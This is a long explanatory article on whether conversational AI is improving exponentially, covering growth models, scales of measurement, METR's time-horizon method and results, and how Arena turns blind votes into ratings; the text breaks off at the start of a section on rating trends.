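# Is conversational AI improving exponentially? What the measurements show

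## What would it mean for conversational ability to grow exponentially?

Conversational AI is software that holds a dialogue with people in ordinary language, either written or spoken. The best-known examples today, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models. These programs learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots date back at least to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Many chatbots used similar hand-written rules for decades afterwards.

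Conversational AI has improved so quickly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 that people often call its progress exponential, a word that in casual use means little more than "very fast". In mathematics, exponential growth is a specific pattern, and whether conversational ability follows it depends first on how that ability is measured.

### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. It then has a constant doubling time, the time it takes to double. If x₀ is the quantity at the start and T the doubling time, the quantity after a time t is

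x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 4 in one year and 1,024 in five years. Exponential growth can also be slow. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Some growth accelerates but is still slower than exponential. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rises by a larger step each year, but the factor from one year to the next falls from 4 to 2.25, then to 1.8 and 1.6. An upward-curving chart is therefore not enough to establish exponential growth. Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. In the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, the curve approaches infinity at a finite date.

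Most growth in the real world meets a limit sooner or later, and the usual model for that is the sigmoid or logistic curve, an S-shape with the formula

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve stands at half its ceiling and stops accelerating. Long before t₀ the second term in the denominator is so much larger than 1 that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to a plain exponential. Around t₀ growth is close to linear. Afterwards the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor per period. With a start at 1 and a ceiling of 100, a sigmoid compares with an exponential as follows:

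| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 |

Up to year 3 the two differ by less than 7%, which ordinary measurement error would easily hide.

The usual way to look for exponential growth is to plot the data on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal factors, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the growth formula gives log x = log x₀ + (t/T) · log 2, a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time T. But the early part of a sigmoid is just as straight on this axis, and bends only as it approaches the inflection point.

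An exponential and a sigmoid can both fit the same measurements of AI progress well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time, and reports that this "time horizon" has grown exponentially since 2019. METR's straight line through the logarithms of the horizons has an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the same measurements for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to one released in November 2025. It also fitted well, and its inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past when they wrote. Their curve missed the measured horizons by less than METR's did, but they acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because they chose their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR had fitted logarithms.

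Ge and colleagues themselves write that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. METR has since measured horizons several times longer than any in the paper's data, so this plateau did not arrive when predicted, but the difficulty with short series remains.

Sigmoids can also combine into something close to an exponential. Ge and colleagues model ability as a product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. In their account, gains from larger models and more data flattened out, and training models to reason step by step then drove further gains. Ability keeps multiplying as long as a new technology takes off when an old one levels out. In their simplified version, though, the growth factor falls as each technology passes its inflection point, and growth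 stops once the last one has passed. On this view, a long exponential results from repeated breakthroughs and continues only if more follow.

### What kind of number can double?

Describing growth as exponential assumes a measure whose values can be meaningfully multiplied. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies measurements by which relations among the numbers correspond to relations among the things measured.

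On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that moving from 5 to 6 is as large a change of opinion as moving from 6 to 7. A rating of a chatbot's answer from one to five stars is also ordinal.

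An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Warming from 10 to 20 °C is the same change as warming from 20 to 30 °C, but 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of 1.6, and in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.1.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length, weight, duration and simple counts are measured on ratio scales, so "twice as much" means the same thing in any unit.

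Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor, so measuring it requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Suppose a chatbot's rating goes from 100 to 200 to 400 in successive years, on a scale whose zero is a convention. The people who run the scale could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any comparison between chatbots. The ratings would then be 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400, which is growth of 9% and then 17% instead of a doubling each year. Ratings on Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by blind votes, have a movable zero like this. On an interval scale, we can still say that the second year's gain was twice the first year's, because moving the zero does not change the differences. An ordinal scale, which gives only the order, does not support even that, because anyone could relabel the ranks 1, 2, 3 as 1, 10, 100 to make growth look explosive, or as 1, 1.1, 1.11 to make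 it look nearly flat.

Stevens therefore held that only ratio scales justify taking logarithms, which is what plotting scores on a logarithmic axis involves. Philosophers have argued about the wider implications of his scheme ever since. Stevens did accept that psychologists average ordinal scores, because doing so often leads to useful results. But that exception helps little here, because an ordinal scale doesn't determine the shape of a growth curve.

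Most tests of AI systems produce percentage scores, which are a trickier case. A percentage has a true zero, so 40% correct is twice 20% correct, but it cannot go above 100%. A score above 50% therefore cannot double, and a score that starts at 20% can keep doubling each year for only two years, reaching 40% and then 80%.

People sometimes draw exponential curves through percentage scores, even though these scores cannot exceed 100%. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four such charts published by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. One showed GDPval, a test that compares AI output with the work of human experts. Its curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would cross 100% around 21 April. The post notes that by the summer the curve would imply that AI beat experts 110% of the time, which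 is impossible. On another chart, of science questions known as GPQA Diamond, the curve was already above the actual scores of the latest eight models.

The post is right that such data cannot support an exponential. Its further conclusion, that AI itself is improving along a logistic curve and slowing down, is weaker because it takes the scores at face value. The test caps scores at 100%, so they flatten as they approach that limit whether the models are stalling or improving quickly. METR measured the length of tasks instead because length has no upper limit.

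### One set of results, several rates of growth

Suppose a model answers 80% of a fixed set of questions correctly in one year, its successor answers 90% the next year, and the model after that 95%. Those three figures are compatible with quite different descriptions of progress:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 90% | 95% | +10 points, then +5: slowing |
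| Wrong answers | 20% | 10% | 5% | halves each year: steady |
| Odds of a correct answer | 4 | 9 | 19 | ×2.25, then ×2.11: more than doubling |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | +0.81, then +0.75: nearly even steps |
| Questions per mistake | 5 | 10 | 20 | doubles each year: exponential |

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 80% correct gives 80/20, or 4. They have a true zero and no ceiling, and can therefore keep doubling when a percentage cannot. Log-odds are simply their (natural) logarithm. The logistic function converts them back into a probability:

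p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where p is the probability and z the log-odds. This is the sigmoid from before with a ceiling of 1. If the log-odds climb by equal steps each year, the odds grow exponentially while the percentage traces an S. The sigmoid in the earlier table is in fact made this way, from odds that start at 1 to 99 and double every year. So one person can call a trend exponential, another can say that it is levelling off, and both can be describing the same test results correctly.

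The more useful description depends on how mistakes affect the user. Someone who checks every answer and fixes the wrong ones has half as much fixing to do each year. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through a ten-answer conversation without one, for a user who needs that, rises from 11% to 35% to 60%, a nearly linear gain of about 25 percentage points a year.

Every row measures success on one particular set of questions. A harder set would have given lower scores and perhaps a different pattern. Odds of 19 instead of 4 also do not make a model nearly five times as good at conversation. Although odds are on a ratio scale, the ability they are supposed to indicate may not be on any scale.

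### What counts as conversational ability

Conversation draws on several skills, and a system can be strong in one and poor in another. It has to be fluent, which means writing sentences that a native speaker would accept as natural. It also has to give helpful answers, since a fluent paragraph can still miss the question. Over a longer exchange, it has to remember what the user said, so that a nut allergy mentioned in the second message still rules out pesto in the thirtieth. It has to follow corrections, and not return to the old assumption two messages after acknowledging the error. In speech, it also has to take turns, which means telling a finished sentence from a pause for thought, replying without an awkward silence, and stopping when the other person interrupts.

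These skills are measured in different units, and several have a built-in limit. Readers' ratings of fluency are ordinal, and they have little room to rise once readers cannot tell the text from a skilled writer's. Keeping track and taking corrections are usually reported as the percentage of cases a system handles properly, which cannot exceed 100. The delay before a spoken reply is a duration, so it is on a ratio scale and could halve every year, but once it is as short as the pauses people leave for one another, halving it again does not improve the conversation. The number of turns a system sustains before its first serious failure is a better candidate for exponential growth, because it is a count with no fixed ceiling and could in principle double year after year.

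Combining all this into a single number requires weights, which help determine the shape of the curve. An index weighted toward fluency could look flat while an index of failure-free turns rose sharply. A claim that "conversational ability" doubles every year is incomplete without a stated measure.

### Ability, inputs and use

Claims of exponential growth in AI often mix up three things: what the systems can do, what goes into making and running them, and how much people use them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) begins its passage on "The exponential growth of AI model capabilities" with research, investment and computing power. It reports that the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. It then turns to a doubling of capabilities every seven months and concludes that AI systems are becoming "over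 three times more capable each year", and over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Here, that quantity is the difficulty of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. Calling the models "3.3 times more capable" assumes that ability rises in proportion to that difficulty, which the growth rate does not establish.

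Inputs are much easier to measure than ability. Computing operations, dollars and hours are on ratio scales, so whether any of them is growing exponentially is a factual question. The effect on ability depends on how much each increase in input adds. If every doubling of computing power added the same number of points to a test score, exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in the score.

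Measures of ability can also reflect inputs without anyone noticing. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* raises the possibility that part of a rising score comes from letting models work longer on each problem, where doing so improves their results. On a set of logic puzzles called Pencil Puzzle Bench, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while a lower-scoring one from a few months earlier cost $0.28. Spending doesn't explain every gain, because the $0.28 model still beat the older o1, which cost $0.83 per attempt. Whether a gain comes from a better model or a longer running time may not matter much to a user who cares only about the answer, but it matters for a forecast, because gains from running time can continue only as long as somebody is willing to pay for more of it.

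Measures of use, such as the number of users, the messages they send and the revenue they bring in, are simple counts that can grow exponentially for a while. They change with price, marketing, habit and whether the chatbot comes preinstalled on a phone. A company could freeze its model, halve the price and see use double within a year without its conversations getting any better.

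## Where does the claim of exponential growth come from, and does it cover conversation?

In 2025 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran the headline "Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially". In February 2026 Coast FM reported, in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, that AI was "getting twice as good at the startling rate of roughly every seven months". Both claims trace back to a chart METR published in March 2025, which plots the time horizons of leading AI models against their release dates.

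According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted screenshots of the chart, and Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, described it as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called it the most famous chart in AI but warned that it might soon be obsolete.

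METR's own claim was narrower. Its chart shows the length of tasks that models can complete doubling, and the tasks are mostly software work. METR's launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that capabilities were clearly rising very fast "in some sense", but that the link to real-world impact was unclear. The models of the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. In a later METR note on common misreadings (2026), one of the main researchers adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Even if a model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex, so each will take longer to fix.

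### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | varied software tasks |
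| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | machine-learning research engineering |

One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. In an eight-hour task, the goal is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

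METR found these times by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, so times of 30 minutes and two hours average out at one hour. For 21 tasks without a human time, the researchers estimated one.

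Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, with access to software tools, and an automatic check marked each attempt as a success or failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark was roughly a human expert's score.

The next step is to relate a model's success rate to task length. Kwa and colleagues use the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, because it is equivalent to

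odds of success = (h / t)^β

When a task is exactly as long as h, the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has odds of 4 on a 15-minute task. It therefore succeeds 80% of the time, which makes 15 minutes its 80% time horizon. On a four-hour task its odds are 1/4, and it succeeds 20% of the time. In the paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of β between about 0.8 and 1.

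A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page METR keeps up to date, gives GPT-5 as an example. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

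To estimate the growth rate, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of 12 frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date. The horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled about as fast, every 204 days.

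The close fit (the R² of 0.98 mentioned earlier) is largely due to this enormous range. If METR's estimate of GPT-2's horizon were off by a factor of two, the error would be one doubling out of nearly 12. The slope of the line can therefore be fairly reliable even when the individual estimates are not, and METR's researchers have always trusted the slope more.

### The measurements since then

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It has 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-ran 14 models on it. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old values for the oldest models. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or a factor of 7 a year, and for those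 released since 2024 it was 89 days, or a factor of 17. Any forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

Some of that acceleration came from the change in tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. This made the line between them steeper, although neither model had changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

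The table lists some of METR's values. Those from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced it in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
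| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart since May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The values for GPT-4 to GPT-5 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

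Progress has been faster than the original trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, a model released in February 2026 would have reached a little over three hours. Opus 4.6, released that month, reached 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval is above five.

Mythos Preview brought the series to the limit of what the suite can measure. METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because the suite has very few tasks that long and none over 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

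METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. MIT Technology Review's account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially where software can check the result, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

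### How reliable are the recent values?

The error METR corrected in March 2026 was in how it fitted the logistic curves. The formula included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so their horizons came out too high. METR (2026) also examined how other reasonable choices would change the results, and most of them lowered the latest horizons.

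In one of these checks, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This only improved the model's record, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The reason is that Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. The curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks.

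A handful of tasks can have just as much influence. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the model succeeded 86 to 100% of the time on four tasks that its predecessor had completed at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how few tasks there are. The original data already had this problem. According to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, it had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which is where the horizons of the leading models of 2025 were.

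The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. This uncertainty matters most for long tasks, because people have timed only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. Correcting for it might lower the latest horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

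The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

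Even if the doubling time is steady, the doublings may not be equally large steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30, and climbs steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from using human time to measure difficulty. This effect cannot explain the growth from one hour to 12 since then.

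Growth also looks slower at higher reliability. In the data that Metavert reproduced, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. This is weak evidence that the two horizons are growing at different rates, because the intervals are wide (27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon) and both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. But someone who needs a system that rarely fails has gained much less from these models than the 50% horizon suggests.

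Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend holds for more realistic work. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from public software projects, the horizon doubled faster, about every 70 days.

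Data from inside companies are less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. On OpenAI's internal work, the horizon at 80% success was much shorter, and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, than extrapolations of the chart would predict. The OpenAI data cover only a few months at one company, but they come from real work that nobody selected for being easy to score.

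### Has the curve already begun to flatten?

Ge and colleagues fitted METR's original data with an S-curve whose inflection point was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical error was about five minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

The comparison is uneven because the two fits minimise different errors. When a fit minimises squared error in minutes, the newest models almost entirely determine the curve. The last model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes. A curve that misses it by 20% is 35 minutes off, which adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that puts GPT-4 at twice its measured 5.4 minutes adds only 29, and one that is wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten adds practically nothing. A fit in minutes therefore mainly describes the last year or so.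 With logarithms, an error by a factor of two adds the same amount in 2019 as in 2025, so the fit describes the whole period.

Later measurements provide a fairer test, because the S-curve implies that horizons will never exceed twice their value at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

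Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the data, reached 289 minutes on the same suite, but its confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so that result alone was not decisive. Later models have scores only on the 1.1 suite, where scores run higher and the equivalent ceiling is about five and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Its confidence interval just reaches down to that ceiling, and the estimate falls to around 5 hours 20 minutes when METR both excludes the public tasks and corrects for noise in the human times. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about three times the ceiling.

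This does not rule out an S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. METR objects to such fits because small changes in the early part of the curve produce very different ceilings. The same weakness makes it hard to exclude a plateau, which is the point of the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

The second model in the paper, which treats ability as a product of separate technologies, has not had a proper test yet. It has two parts:

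horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" covers the gains from larger models and more data, and "reasoning" covers the gains from training in step-by-step reasoning, which only the newer models have had. The fit determines the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so we can't tell from the spring 2026 measurements which curve is right. In its November update, METR found continued exponential growth on checkable tasks. This is evidence against the flattening, though the update covers only the first months in which the curves diverge.

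The paper's statistical case for this model is thin. The squared error is 204 with S-curves for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials for both, but this gap is weak evidence about which shape is right. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks rather than minimising this error. Minimising it would have given the exponential version an error of 340 or less, because that version includes METR's plain exponential, whose error is 340, as the special case where the reasoning term is zero.

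They acknowledge most of these limits. They call continued exponential growth plausible, describe their own account as a competing hypothesis, and write in the conference version that they did not set out "to establish a rigorous forecast".

### No time horizon for conversation

METR's tasks are very unlike conversation. The model receives complete instructions at the start and then works alone until it finishes or runs out of time. No one answers its questions, changes their mind or misunderstands it. METR states in its note on misreadings that the suite has "no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human".

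METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a version of the method to fields outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR has not published a time horizon for conversation. Because horizons differ so much between fields, we cannot infer how well Opus 4.6 holds a conversation from the 12 hours it reached on software tasks.

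A time horizon for conversation would also be hard to define. METR uses human working time as a stand-in for difficulty, but the length of a conversation depends on both people in it. A tutor may need 40 minutes to explain fractions because the pupil needs 40 minutes to understand them, and a tutor who finishes in ten is not necessarily better. METR also requires tasks that can't be split into independent parts, so a chat with 100 unrelated questions would count as 100 short tasks. Each conversation would also have to be clearly judged a success or failure, which is easy for booking a table but much harder for comforting someone.

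The trend might still extend to conversation, because METR found similar exponential growth in several fields whose time horizons differ greatly. Some of the underlying skills probably carry over as well. In a sample of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 cases, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. A system that repeats its mistakes less often should also be better at accepting a correction from a user. But the improvement was not uniform, since o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

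The way models are trained is another reason to doubt that the growth rate carries over to conversation. As MIT Technology Review's report on the November update explains, much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works best when software can check the answer. Whether a reply was tactful, or clear to a particular reader, is a matter of judgement, and the models were weakest at judgement in METR's newest tests.

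## How are blind votes between chatbots turned into a score, and how fast has it risen?

People can judge qualities that software cannot check, such as tact, by choosing which of two replies they prefer. The voting site Arena has collected such choices since spring 2023 and uses them to compute a rating for each chatbot. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site as Chatbot Arena. The site later became a company called LMArena, which is now named Arena. In its 22 November 2026 edition, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes on text answers.

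### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site names the models only after the vote, so a famous name cannot influence the choice.

Visitors choose their own prompts. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, LMSYS sorted 50,000 of these prompts by topic and found requests ranging from role-play to programming advice. One visitor asked for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around an adventurer, and another asked for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs. The text rating therefore covers more than conversation in the narrow sense, and a model can gain points by being good at mathematics or code.

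LMArena (2025) shows the best and newest models more often than others because visitors want to try them. This also gives a new model enough votes for a rating sooner.

### From votes to a rating

Arena at first used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. After each vote, the winner takes points from the loser:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win probability calculated from the two ratings. With Arena's K of 4, a model gains 2 points for beating an equally rated opponent and 3.6 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

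Elo ratings give recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve or decline over the years. Most language models do not change after release, so the order of the votes should not affect their scores, but feeding in the same votes in reverse order produces a noticeably different ranking. In December 2023, LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

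The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength s. The odds that one model beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so a model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Strengths multiply, which makes them awkward to read in a table, so Arena converts them to a logarithmic scale:

rating = 1,000 + 400 · log₁₀(s)

If A and B now stand for the two models' ratings, the win probability is

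P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

and the odds are 10^((A − B)/400). Only the difference between the ratings matters:

| Lead in points | Odds of winning a vote | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |

In a technical note on extensions of the method, Arena says it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". The note's formula for win probability uses base e (about 2.7). If the ratings followed that formula, a 400-point lead would mean odds of only about 2.7 to 1, and a 100-point lead would mean a win rate of 56% instead of 64%. But the site's rating code follows the chess convention, with a base of 10 and a scale of 400, so the formula and table above are the right way to read the ratings.

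To find the ratings, a computer looks for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose visitors cast 100 votes on each pairing of three models, A, B and C. A beats B in 64 votes and B beats C in 76. Taken alone, these results put A 100 points above B and B 200 points above C, so A should beat C 85% of the time. But A wins only 80 of their 100 votes. No three ratings reproduce all three results exactly, and the best fit is a compromise:

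| Pairing | Actual votes for the first model | Fitted win rate | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64 of 100 | 62% | 84 points |
| B against C | 76 of 100 | 74% | 181 points |
| A against C | 80 of 100 | 82% | 265 points |

The fit misses each pairing by about two votes but matches every model's total. A won 144 votes overall, and the fitted rates also predict 144. Every result affects every rating, so two models can be compared even if no visitor saw them side by side, as long as a chain of opponents connects them. This is why the 2023 and 2026 models can appear in the same ranking.

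A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so frequent ties narrow the gaps between ratings. If a model wins 50 votes, loses 20 and ties 30, it scores 65 out of 100, which is a lead of 108 rating points. Without the ties, it would have won 50 of 70 and led by 159.

### What happens to the votes before the fit

Arena discards some votes and adjusts the weight of others. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it strengthened two filters in July 2025. One limits how often identical prompts count and removes around 10% of votes. The other drops conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's name, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025, Arena added a filter for users whose voting looks arbitrary.

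Arena also corrects for the uneven choice of pairs. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to pairings that appear often, so that popular models do not dominate the fit. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes this reweighting. The default text leaderboard also uses "style control", which adjusts for answer length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024).

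The largest recent change was to the source of the votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting those votes. These comparisons include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate how much the bias helps a model and remove that advantage from the rating.

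Only clear choices count in these new comparisons. Since ties pull ratings together, this change should, if anything, spread them apart.

### A straight line in points, an exponential in odds

In February 2025, a group of forecasters tried to predict how well future AI agents would do at programming and research. They predicted a model's rating from its release date, then predicted its test results from the rating. They found that the ratings of frontier models had risen linearly with release date, and that every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training had gone with the same gain in points.

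The line rises by about 159 points a year:

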